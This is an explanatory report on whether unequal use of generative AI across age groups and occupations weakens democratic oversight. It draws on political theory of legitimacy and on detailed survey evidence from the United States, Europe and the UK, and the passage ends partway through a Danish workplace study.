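# Uneven AI use across age groups and democratic oversight of AI

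## The argument that unequal AI use weakens democratic oversight

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are its most familiar form. Younger people and office professionals use it far more than older people and many service and manual workers do. Governments have begun to write rules for it. Democratic oversight of AI is the public's power, through elections, legislatures, regulators and consultation, to direct and check those who build, use and regulate it. Much of the public has little experience with generative AI.

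People disagree about whether unequal AI use weakens democratic oversight. Some worry that inexperience with AI distorts public opinion about it, which then distorts how people vote and weakens the legitimacy of the resulting policy. A policy is legitimate when people have good reason to accept it even if they disagree with it. Others think people don't need to use a technology to have a say over it.

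"AI use" means that a person knowingly uses generative AI tools themselves. Someone who reads a search summary without realising that AI wrote it does not count as a user. The "age gap" is the difference in AI use between age groups, usually in percentage points.

### The four steps

The argument that the gap harms oversight has four steps:

1. Older people, and people in some occupations, use AI less.
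2. People who use AI less judge it worse, or at least differently.
3. This difference in judgement reaches elections and policy.
4. The resulting policy is less sound or less legitimate than it would be if experience were more even.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, supports the early steps of this argument. In *Import AI 438*, Clark (2025) described asking Anthropic's coding tool for a predator-prey simulation and getting in about five minutes what had taken Clark several weeks a decade earlier. Clark argued that most AI progress stays hidden from people who lack the time and curiosity for such experiments, and who therefore ask chatbots simple questions, such as how to roast a turkey. Clark also predicted that by the summer of 2026 many people who worked with the most advanced systems would feel they lived in a parallel world. Anthropic sells the tool, so Clark has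 an interest in the idea that unimpressed people have not seen the best of it, though the idea could still be right.

The last step of the argument usually depends on what citizens know about AI. In *AI literacy*, an article for The Conversation, Schiff and colleagues (2025) warned that citizens without basic AI literacy are poorly equipped to understand the automated decisions that shape their lending, health care and government services. They saw a danger that a handful of multinational companies would end up deciding important parts of society's future. *AI literacy is not a luxury*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, applied similar reasoning to European law. It criticised proposed amendments that would make promoting AI literacy voluntary for companies instead of obligatory.

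Each step of the argument can fail separately, but the link between use and opinion is the weakest, because a correlation between the two has several possible causes. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, a low opinion may keep people from using it, or a third factor, such as an office job, may produce both. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) sorted the public into power users, doubters and resisters. Doubters still think of AI as glitchy chatbots and do not use its full capabilities. Resisters understand AI, believe they know where it is heading and want no part of it. This is a journalist's typology, with no estimate of the size of each group, but it shows a gap in the argument, because more practice might change doubters' minds, whereas resisters abstain because of a judgement they have already made.

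Public opinion shapes AI policy only if voters care enough about AI for it to affect their choices and officials respond to them. *Lost in Translation* (2025), subtitled "Policymakers are not really listening to Citizen Concerns about AI", disputes that officials respond. If officials ignore the public, lopsided public opinion cannot skew policy, although ignoring the public would itself be a democratic failing.

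The distortion can also favour people who use AI. In an election, an older non-user's vote counts as much as a young programmer's, but an online consultation about AI may draw mostly people who already follow the subject, which would give users too much influence.

### The opposing case

AI affects people whether or not they use it. A screening program, for example, can reject a job applicant who has never used a chatbot. *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026), from Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology and society, listed questions Americans already ask: how automated systems assess job applicants, whether AI tutors help students learn, and whether data centres raise local electricity bills.

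This argument rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray traced it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, that what touches all must have the approval of all, and noted that many scholars credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl wrote of a right to participate in government, but several of the theorists Fung and Gray discuss extend the principle to companies, which matters for AI because companies make many of the decisions.

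On this view, people who don't use AI have a claim to take part in decisions about it, even if they know nothing about chatbots. It is harder to establish that their claim is *equal* to a user's. Dahl himself saw that the principle seems to favour giving more say to people with more at stake. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, argues more generally that if rights to participate rest on interests, it is far from obvious that they should be equal. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, considered several ways of weighting votes. Under one, a person's vote counts in proportion to how much the decision affects their interests compared with other people's. Under another, from Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, everyone gets the same total voting power and can divide it among decisions as they like, so someone who cared a great deal about AI could use more of it there.

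Proportional weighting would not obviously help heavy users, though, because AI use is a poor measure of what someone has at stake. A translator who loses work to AI may have more to lose than an accountant who uses it every day for email. Mark Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* ties the right to inclusion to people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination, and a livelihood fits that description better than a convenient tool does. Fung and Gray also describe a simpler route to equality, which is to give the same vote to everyone who is affected above a set threshold. If AI changes work, schooling and public services as much as its developers expect, nearly every adult will be above any reasonable threshold.

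Electricity offers a precedent. By 1930, nearly 90% of American urban homes had electricity, but only about 10% of farms did (Axios, *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, 2026). Closing the gap took a federal agency and years of loans. Farm families' lack of electricity was no reason to give them less say over electricity policy, because it was one of the problems that policy had to address.

Users are not neutral judges of AI. Axios observed that investors, technology giants and power users were taking the clearest gains from it, while ordinary Americans had to absorb the disruption to jobs, energy and information. Someone whose income depends on cheap access to the best models has a reason to dislike rules that would slow them down. Enthusiasm can also come from knowing too little. Longoni, Stephanie Tully and Gil Appel found in *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity*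 that people who understood AI less were more open to using it. Their explanation is that such people are more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities. The pattern was different for tasks that people did not think required distinctively human qualities.

Data & Society went further and questioned whether skill with AI is the right qualification for overseeing it. The institute pointed to workers who bargain collectively over AI, activists who contest permits for data centres, and parents who press schools to change what they buy. These people need to know how a union contract or a planning hearing works. At a series of public library events about AI, the institute also heard from people who used AI for everyday tasks but were uneasy about it, though people who choose to attend such events are not a representative sample of users.

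That reasoning works well for a data centre down the road but less well for a rule about testing new models before release, because a voter who last tried a chatbot in 2023 may have an out-of-date idea of what the tests are for. The argument from unequal use is still partly right here, but such a voter lacks knowledge, which people can acquire without becoming regular users.

### Use, knowledge and confidence

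Surveys often fail to distinguish between hands-on use of AI, knowledge about it, and people's confidence in their own knowledge or skill. A test can reveal knowledge. A retired engineer might understand language models well and never use one, while a student might use one every day, feel expert, and wrongly assume that it looks up each answer in a database.

Researchers usually measure people's confidence in their knowledge of AI, because asking is easier than testing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a systematic review that found 16 scales for AI literacy. Only three required people to perform a task, and the rest asked them to rate their own ability. According to *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), what people think they know is often unrelated or only weakly related to what they actually know, including about AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026)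 defends self-reports for measuring subjective things such as confidence, but a respondent who claims to know a lot may be right, overconfident or too modest. A survey question such as "how much do you know about AI?" therefore measures confidence, even when a headline presents the answer as knowledge.

People who use AI also differ in how much they use it. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 and someone who runs coding agents all day both count as having "ever used" AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026), drawing on data from Anthropic, placed the real divide between experienced users and newcomers. Any figure for AI use therefore needs a frequency (ever, weekly or daily) and a setting (at work or anywhere).

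### What a survey can show about age

Suppose a survey finds that 25-year-olds use AI more than 70-year-olds. If this is an age effect, the difference comes from people's current age. Retired people, for example, have fewer reports to write. If it is a cohort effect, the difference comes from when people were born, and today's heavy users will carry the habit into old age. Period effects act on everybody at the time of the survey. For example, use might rise at all ages at once if phone makers put a chatbot on every handset.

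One survey cannot separate the effects of age and cohort, because a person's age in a given year also fixes their year of birth. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* separated age, period and cohort effects on marriage by applying a statistical model to nearly 60 years of American census data. It found that Millennials were less likely to marry than earlier generations had been at the same ages, and it recommends at least 50 years of data for this kind of work. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nobody can yet do the same analysis for chatbot use. It is therefore unclear whether the age gap will close as generations replace one another or whether people will use AI less when they retire.

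How a survey finds its respondents also matters. A probability sample begins with a random draw from a list or panel meant to cover the whole population. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* explains that most probability-based panels in the United States recruit members by drawing home addresses or telephone numbers at random, so researchers know each member's chance of selection. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, which is a particular problem for surveys about AI because a 75-year-old who volunteers for online surveys is probably more comfortable with computers than most 75-year-olds. Pollsters can reweight the results so that each age group counts in proportion to its share of the population, but reweighting cannot supply the views of offline people whom the sample never reached.

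In 2021 Pew gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all, and reported the results in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Enns and Marshall (2026) replied in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that readers can no longer judge a survey's accuracy by the label "probability". Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since one of the probability panels was Pew's own and Enns and Marshall work for a firm that sells both kinds of sample. But when the question is who is online and who is not, the burden is on researchers who use opt-in samples to show that they have reached people who are offline.

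### Three kinds of legitimacy

The argument's last step combines two complaints, that policy is less sound and that it is less legitimate. A distinction from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf helps separate them. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) asked what could give people a moral duty to obey collective decisions they disagree with, and distinguished two answers. Input legitimacy comes from government *by* the people, meaning that decisions should start from what citizens really want. Output legitimacy comes from government *for* the people, meaning that decisions should solve common problems and protect minorities from abuse.

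Under the input standard, a vote from someone who has never used AI is as good as any other. Someone who argues from unequal use can object only that a preference based on a false picture of AI is not quite the voter's own, which is a reason to improve public debate rather than to discount anyone's vote. Scharpf also held that majority rule has authority only when the majority gives some weight to the minority's welfare. On this view, a majority that rarely uses AI may restrict it, provided that the majority considers the harm to people who depend on it. Experience matters more under the output standard, because people who know what a system does may notice which rules will fail.

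Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third kind of legitimacy, called throughput legitimacy. It depends on whether the process between the public's demands and the final policy works, whether officials answer for it, whether outsiders can see into it, and whether it is open to those with a stake. In 2010 Schmidt hoped that the three kinds could reinforce one another. Schmidt's 2013 journal article emphasized that a good process seldom makes up for bad policy or minimal participation, but a biased or incompetent process discredits both.

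*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a public deliberation if AI helped to run it, and that those who saw AI as risky were the most reluctant. A government that used AI to moderate a discussion of AI policy could therefore bias the discussion by deterring some of the sceptics it most needed to hear.

### Where the evidence bears on the argument

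Nine cases supply evidence on the four steps.

| Case | Step | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's 2026 survey of chatbot use and opinion | 1 and 2 | Do use and opinion both differ by age? |
| Surveys of AI use at work | 1 | How far does use differ by occupation as well as age? |
| A British experiment | 2 | Does using AI change people's opinions of it? |
| A seven-country survey | 2 and 3 | Who wants governments to regulate AI? |
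| The 2026 United States midterm elections | 3 | Did opinions about AI affect an election? |
| Laws on children's use of AI chatbots | 3 and 4 | How do adults make rules for users too young to vote? |
| California's public consultation on AI | 4, input and throughput | Whose views reach the state? |
| Citizens' panels on AI | 4, input and throughput | Can a group chosen by lot, within quotas that match the population, deliberate well across differences in experience? |
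| The proposal for a global citizens' assembly on AI | 4, input | Could people have a say over AI decisions made outside their own country? |

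## Pew's 2026 survey of chatbot use and opinion by age

If unequal AI use distorts public opinion, the age groups that use AI least should judge it differently from those that use it most. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports on a survey of American adults' AI use and opinions. Consistent with the premise of unequal use, younger adults used chatbots far more than older adults did, but they were also more likely to expect AI to harm society.

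### How the survey worked

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from its American Trends Panel, a probability sample, between 17 and 23 February 2026. According to its *Methodology* (2026), 4,930 answered online and 189 by telephone. The telephone interviews help to include people who are offline. The margin of error was 1.6 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for any single age group.

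Of the panel members invited to this survey, 87% took part. The response rate was 3% after accounting for people who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew Research Center reweights its results, but there is no census data on interest in technology to weight them against. If people who dislike computers also avoid survey panels, the true share of non-users is somewhat higher than the published figure.

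### Who used chatbots, and for what

Overall, 49% of adults said they ever used a chatbot, and 24% said they used one daily. The table gives percentages of all adults in each age group, except in the row on work, which covers only employed adults.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Use one daily | 31 | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| Use one to search for information | 54 | 53 | 37 | 20 |
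| Use one for tasks at work | 41 | 43 | 29 | 18 |
| Use one to create or edit images or videos | 34 | 34 | 18 | 5 |
| Use one for medical advice | 27 | 25 | 17 | 11 |
| Use one for emotional support or advice | 20 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Very or extremely confident in using one | 31 | 23 | 12 | 6 |
| Have heard a lot about chatbots | 66 | 52 | 35 | 20 |
| Read AI summaries in search results | 72 | 68 | 59 | 38 |

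People in their thirties and forties used chatbots daily about as often as people under 30. The sharper drop comes after 50.

Older users also used chatbots for fewer purposes. Nearly all users aged 65 and over searched for information, and about half asked for medical advice, but fewer than one in ten sought emotional support, compared with about three in ten users under 30. Two chatbot users may therefore have quite different products in mind when a pollster asks them about AI.

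The confidence figures are misleadingly low for older people because they include everyone who never uses a chatbot. Among users only, about 47% of those under 30 were very or extremely confident, compared with about 26% of those 65 and over, which narrows the difference from fivefold to less than double. That confidence may be misplaced. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on a survey from summer 2026, found that 82% of daily users believed they understood the basics of how AI works. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right, and the public as a whole got 48%.

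Among people aged 65 and over, 23% used chatbots, while 38% read AI search summaries and another 14% were unsure whether they did. Many older Americans therefore encounter generative AI without seeking it out.

Most non-users had reasons other than a lack of skill for not using chatbots. In *Americans and AI 2026*, the full report on the survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about their personal information, and 45% distrust of chatbots' accuracy. Only 29% named not knowing how to use them. About two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Lessons in using chatbots might help the 29%, but probably not people who avoid chatbots because they distrust them.

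### Is the age gap closing?

In August 2024, 55% of adults under 30 and 12% of those 65 and over said they had used a chatbot. By February 2026 the figures were 66% and 23%. The gap was 43 percentage points both times, but the younger group went from being about 4.6 times as likely to have used one to about 2.9 times as likely.

| Measure, under 30 compared with 65+ | August 2024 | February 2026 | Gap |
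|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 55 − 12 = 43 | 66 − 23 = 43 | Unchanged |
| Ratio of the shares who use chatbots | 55 / 12 = 4.6 | 66 / 23 = 2.9 | Narrower |
| Odds ratio | (55/45) / (12/88) = 9.0 | (66/34) / (23/77) = 6.5 | Narrower |
| Ratio of the shares who do not | 88 / 45 = 2.0 | 77 / 34 = 2.3 | Wider |

The odds of use are the number of users for each non-user, and the odds ratio is the younger group's odds divided by the older group's. Statisticians often prefer it because simple ratios depend on whether one counts users or non-users. Users nearly doubled in the older group and grew by a fifth in the younger, while non-users fell by only an eighth in the older group and by about a quarter in the younger.

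The difference in percentage points is probably the most useful measure for democratic oversight. In both 2024 and 2026, a group of 100 voters under 30 would have included 43 more chatbot users than a group of 100 voters over 65. People aged 30 to 49, however, nearly caught up with the youngest adults on every measure. Their use rose from 41% to 61%, which cut the difference from 14 points to 5.

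A change in the question makes the 2024 and 2026 figures harder to compare. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) shows that the 2024 question was "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and that Pew asked it only of people who had heard of chatbots. The 28% who had heard nothing about them were counted as non-users. In 2026, Pew asked everyone whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have said yes in 2024 and would probably say no in 2026. If young people were more likely to have tried a chatbot and stopped, the new wording made the age gap look smaller.

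Figures for ChatGPT alone give some reason to suspect this. In the *Appendix* to the full report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) tracked its use from 2023. Under the old wording, the difference between the youngest and oldest groups grew from 29 points in 2023 to 48 in 2025, while the odds ratio stayed at about 12. In 2026, with the new wording, the difference fell to 42 points and the odds ratio to about 6.7. Some of the narrowing is surely real, though it is hard to say how much. Use among people 65 and over rose from 10% in 2025 to 19% in 2026, and a stricter question is unlikely to produce an increase.

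NORC, a research organisation that runs its own probability panel, avoids the wording problem in its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by repeating one question about personal use of AI. Between April and November 2025, use rose from 54% to 73% among adults under 30 and from 36% to 50% among those 60 and over, so the gap grew from 18 points to 23. The report describes the gap as narrowing, and it did shrink by three points after August, but with about 1,100 respondents in each round, a change that small could easily be chance. Older adults are clearly taking up AI, though the evidence that they are catching up with the youngest is weak.

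### The groups that use AI most are not the most hopeful

Pew asked the same 5,119 people what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Among adults under 30, 48% expected a negative effect, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49, 38% of those aged 50 to 64 and 35% of those 65 and over. Between 14% and 18% of each age group expected a positive effect. When asked about AI's effect on themselves, 37% of the youngest group and 28% of the oldest expected it to be negative.

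Part of the difference arises because older people were more often unsure. When asked about AI's effect on society, 21% of people 65 and over were not sure, compared with 8% of those under 30. Excluding unsure respondents, 52% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest expected harm, which narrows the difference from 13 points to 8. People aged 80 may also not expect to live through the 20 years they were asked about, which may help explain why 29% of the oldest group could not say how AI would affect them personally.

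Pew Research Center found that opinions about the pace of AI differed little by age. In every age group, 61% to 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

NORC found in November 2025 that individual users were more optimistic about AI than non-users, with 66% of daily users saying it would make American society better, compared with 19% of people who never used it. Yet 52% of adults under 30 thought it would make society worse, almost the same as the 54% among all adults.

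Users can be more hopeful than non-users even if the age group with the most users is the less hopeful one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that, at any age, users are 20 points less likely than non-users to expect harm. To match Pew's totals, about 61% of young non-users and 41% of young users would have to expect harm, compared with 40% of older non-users and 20% of older users. If both age groups used AI equally, the gap between them would then be about 22 points instead of the 13 in Pew's totals. Young people's greater use would be making the gap look smaller, and something other than inexperience would have to explain their pessimism.

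The link between use and hope also depends on what pollsters ask, since people can expect a technology to improve society and still worry about it. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, barely below the 50% of all adults.

### Did younger adults become more worried than older ones?

In earlier Pew surveys, older adults were usually more worried than younger adults. Those surveys asked a different question, whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) extends the series to June 2026. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

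| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | 65+ minus 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 12 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 16 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 19 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 20 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 9 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 4 |

On this question, the oldest adults were still slightly more worried than the youngest in June 2026, although McClain and Park treat the two groups as level. So the apparent reversal, with the young now the most worried, comes partly from comparing two different questions. The February question was about consequences over 20 years and let people answer "not sure", which older people often did. The June question was about present feelings and had no such option.

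Changes in question wording do not explain the convergence between age groups. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the concerned-or-excited question changed only after the 2021 survey, which had included a short definition of AI. Since 2024, with identical wording, concern has risen by 16 points among adults under 30, fallen by 9 among those aged 50 to 64, and stayed the same among those 65 and over.

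Chatbot use rose in all of these groups over roughly the same period, but concern about AI fell in only one. If more experience reliably made people more comfortable with AI, concern should have fallen in every group. Group averages can't show how starting to use AI affects an individual's concern, but these are evidence against the prediction that public worry will fade as use spreads.

Expected job losses are one plausible reason for the change among the young. McClain and Park found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among people 65 and over, it rose from 58% to 63%. People starting their careers have more to lose if jobs disappear, though the survey did not establish that expecting job losses caused the wider concern.

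### Why other polls give different totals

Polls from 2026 disagree about how many Americans use AI at all.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February | Ever use an AI chatbot | 49% |
| YouGov | February | Have used AI | 63% |
| Ipsos, for Epoch AI | March | Used an AI service in the past week | 50% |
| SSRS | May | Used an AI platform in the past week | 65% |
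| Rutgers | July–August | Have used at least one major AI tool | 72% |

Survey estimates differ partly because some questions ask about "AI" and others about "chatbots". In Pew's February survey, 36% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, but only 16% used chatbots that often. YouGov (2026) asked about AI in general in the same month and found a higher share of users overall than Pew did, although only 23% said they used it regularly.

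The prompts in a survey also affect how much AI use people report. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) found use in a single week to be as high as Pew's figure for people who *ever* use a chatbot. Both surveys used probability panels and were conducted two weeks apart. Ipsos showed respondents a list of services, which probably reminded some of tools they would not have called chatbots. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) put use in the past week higher still, at 65%.

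Estimates of AI use also depend on how pollsters recruit respondents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used two methods within a few months. In its *Polling on AI usage* (2025), an online survey from late 2025, 3,382 of 5,660 participants (60% before weighting) had used AI in the past week. Its March 2026 survey with Ipsos, which used a probability panel, found 50%. Use is unlikely to have fallen that much over the winter, so the change of method probably explains most of the drop. Rutgers used an online opt-in sample with quotas and counted anyone who had ever used a major tool, both of which push the total up. It also surveyed people five months after Pew did.

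Trends are therefore most reliable when measured within one survey series that keeps its wording fixed. Even small edits can matter. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that its October questions, which replaced "past week" with "past 7 days" among other changes, may not be comparable with its earlier ones.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Official figures for the European Union show an even wider age gap. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), from the EU's statistical office, reports that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 surveyed in 2025 had used generative AI in the previous three months. The share was 64% among those aged 16 to 24 and 7% among those aged 65 to 74. That 57-point gap is almost twice the gap between the EU countries with the most and least use, Denmark (48%) and Romania (18%).

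The EU survey covered around 330,000 people, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026), making it much larger than the American ones. Its age gap is not directly comparable with Pew's because the youngest European band contains more students, the question covers three months instead of "ever", and most countries did their interviews about a year earlier. Education may also explain some of the gap, since 49% of highly educated Europeans used generative AI, against 22% of those with little or no formal education, and older Europeans tend to have less schooling.

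Among Europeans who did not use it, 64% said the main reason was that they felt no need, 14% were unsure how to use it, and 7% named privacy or security. A far larger share of non-users in the United States named privacy, but they could give several major reasons, while the European figures count only the main one.

*Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found that 54% of adults used AI tools, including 79% of those aged 16 to 24 and 74% of those aged 25 to 34. So less than half of those aged 35 and over must use them. Ofcom interviewed 7,533 people in autumn 2025, some online and some face to face. It had changed its methods since the previous year, so it treats comparisons over time as indicative only.

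Face-to-face interviews are valuable for surveying the oldest groups. The UK's science and technology department, DSIT (2026), found that 95% of adults had used the internet in the past three months, but only 78% of those aged 75 to 84 and 46% of those aged 85 and over had done so. An online poll would miss most people aged 85 and over. The EU figures stop at age 74, just before internet use begins to drop.

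### What the surveys cannot show about generations

Repeated surveys can rule out some explanations. ChatGPT use among Americans 65 and over rose from 4% in 2023 to 19% in 2026. People who turned 65 in between make up perhaps a fifth of that group, and in 2023 only 13% of those aged 50 to 64 used ChatGPT. At that rate, their arrival would have added less than two points. Most of the increase must have come from older people starting to use it, a period effect.

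By similar arithmetic, many young adults must have become more worried themselves between 2024 and 2026. The group aged 18 to 29 covers twelve birth years, so about a sixth of its members were replaced in that time. If nobody who stayed in the group had changed their mind, a 16-point rise in concern would have required the newcomers to be 96 points more concerned than the people they replaced.

It is unknown whether today's age gap in use will last. The 42% of people aged 50 to 64 who use chatbots may keep using them in retirement, which would raise the figure for the over-65s, or many may stop. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people from work into retirement.

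## Surveys of AI use at work by age and occupation

Most people over 65 have retired, and some people use AI only because their job requires it. Part of the age gap in AI use may therefore come from who works and what work they do. Surveys of workers help separate these causes from age itself. The distinction matters for democratic oversight because, if occupation strongly affects AI use, the people with little experience of AI include many young shop assistants and builders as well as pensioners.

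### How American employees use AI

The polling company Gallup regularly asks American employees how often they use AI in their role. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports the answers of 23,717 employees from February 2026. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds figures from August.

| Use of AI at work | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 13% | 16% |
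| A few times a week or more | 28% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 50% | 53% |

Half of American employees use AI at work, as is often claimed, but only if those who use it a few times a year are counted. In August, about 40% of employees who used AI did so less often than a few times a week. Gallup surveys a probability panel, but it asks about AI in general, not only chatbots.

AI use differs greatly by industry. In August, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. Daily use ranged from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), reporting on an earlier Gallup survey, wrote that use was less common in retail, health care and manufacturing. They described a Home Depot worker whose employer neither asked him to use AI nor tried to stop him. Industry figures probably understate the differences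 between occupations, because each industry includes many occupations. A hospital, for example, employs both porters and accountants.

Bosses used AI most often in Gallup's February survey, according to Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026). Kemp suggests that leaders more often have desk jobs in which AI is useful for analysis, communication and planning. Bosses also tend to be older than the people they manage, which probably narrows the age gap in AI use at work.

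### How well occupational exposure predicts use

Occupational exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that generative AI could help with or do. It describes what is technically possible, and workers in a highly exposed occupation may not use AI at all. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, tested how closely the two are related in Europe, using a variant of this measure that takes four steps to calculate:

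1. Language models rate the tasks listed in an international survey of adult skills. They judge whether AI could meaningfully reduce the time each task takes, either directly or as part of other software.
2. Each worker in that survey gets a score that combines these ratings with how often the worker does each task.
3. The fifth of jobs with the highest scores count as highly exposed.
4. An occupation's exposure is the share of its workers who have highly exposed jobs.

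Information technology professionals and technicians have the highest exposure, followed by legal, social and cultural professionals. Refuse workers and food preparation assistants have the lowest.

Henseke applied these scores to the European Working Conditions Survey, a face-to-face survey of 36,644 workers in 35 countries, conducted mostly in the first half of 2024. Only 12% said they used AI such as ChatGPT at work. That figure is now badly out of date, but the differences between occupations are still informative. In the least exposed fifth of jobs, 1.5% of workers used AI, compared with about 25% in the most exposed fifth.

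Exposed occupations also employ more graduates and more people who use computers all day, so Henseke checked how much of the link remained after accounting for such differences. The unit is one standard deviation of exposure, which measures how much it varies across occupations.

| What Henseke held constant | Extra AI use for each standard deviation of exposure |
|---|---|
| Country, age, sex and foreign birth | 10.1 points |
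| Also education, seniority and computer use | 6.6 points |
| Also employment status, workplace size and industry | 4.9 points |

About half of the original link remains among otherwise similar workers in the same industry, so the other half reflects who holds the exposed jobs and where they work.

Exposure also raised use more among some employees than others. Graduates' lead over non-graduates grew by 2.7 points for each standard deviation of exposure. Employees whose work was more abstract, with more problem-solving, learning and difficult decisions, were also further ahead in exposed occupations, as were those with more say in how their organisation ran. Training, control over one's own tasks and workplace size made no clear difference when Henseke considered all these factors together.

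In the jobs where AI could do the most, the survey found that employees with little influence over decisions at work also tend to have less experience with AI. They may therefore depend more on unions and legislation to shape how employers use a technology they know less well. The survey can't establish whether having influence at work leads people to use AI or whether a third factor, such as a better employer, explains both.

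American data show even more clearly that exposure is an imperfect guide to use. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their tasks they used generative AI for, and compared the answers with several published exposure scores. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their exposure predicted, possibly because of privacy rules or modest technology skills. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that all office workers are experienced users.

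AI use also varies among people with the same job. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that more than 80% of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% had at least half.

Employers explain some of these differences. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that 43% of surveyed workers in the United States and 32% in six European countries used generative AI for their job in early 2026. Differences in the workforce, in the kinds of firms and in whether employers encouraged AI use accounted statistically for nearly all of that gap. This suggests that many people's experience of AI depends on their employer's decisions.

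### Retirement, occupation and age

An age gap in AI use at work among all adults can have at least three sources. Older people are less likely to have a job, those who do may work in different occupations, and older workers may use AI less than younger colleagues who do the same work. The hypothetical figures below show how to separate the three.

| Hypothetical population | Younger adults | Older adults |
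|---|---|---|
| Have a job | 80% | 20% |
| Workers who have office jobs | 60% | 40% |
| Office workers who use AI at work | 70% | 50% |
| Manual workers who use AI at work | 20% | 10% |

Among younger workers, 60% have office jobs and 70% of those use AI, while 40% have manual jobs and 20% of those use it, so 50% of younger workers use AI at work. The same calculation gives 26% for older workers. Reweighting the older workers so that 60% also have office jobs raises their figure to 34%.

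| Comparison | Younger | Older | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Workers only | 50% | 26% | 24 points |
| Workers, with the younger group's mix of jobs | 50% | 34% | 16 points |

In this example, 11 points of the gap come from retirement and 8 from occupation, which leaves a 16-point gap between people with the same kind of job. The division is approximate, since the remaining gap would be 14 points if the younger workers had the older group's mix of jobs instead.

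Differences in occupation can also hide an age gap. Suppose 40% of the younger workers had office jobs, compared with 60% of the older ones. AI use would then be 40% among younger workers and 34% among older ones, a gap of only 6 points, even though younger workers would still use AI much more in each kind of job. A similar effect may apply to the youngest American adults, many of whom work in shops and restaurants. In Pew's 2026 survey, employed adults under 30 used chatbots for work slightly less than those aged 30 to 49.

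In Pew's figures, employed adults under 30 were 23 percentage points more likely than those aged 65 and over to use a chatbot for work tasks, so retirement can't explain the whole age gap in use.

### Age among people who do the same job

The best evidence on how AI use varies with age within occupations comes from Denmark. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) worked with the national statistics office to invite 100,000 people to take a survey. The invitees worked in 11 occupations where ChatGPT could save time, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. About 18,000 people completed the survey between November 2023 and January 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to government records of age, earnings and work history, so they did not have to rely on respondents' memories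 for these details.

Overall, 41% of respondents had used ChatGPT for work. The share was about 64% among marketing specialists and journalists but about 18% among financial advisers and accountants, who handle sensitive information. All four are office jobs exposed to AI.

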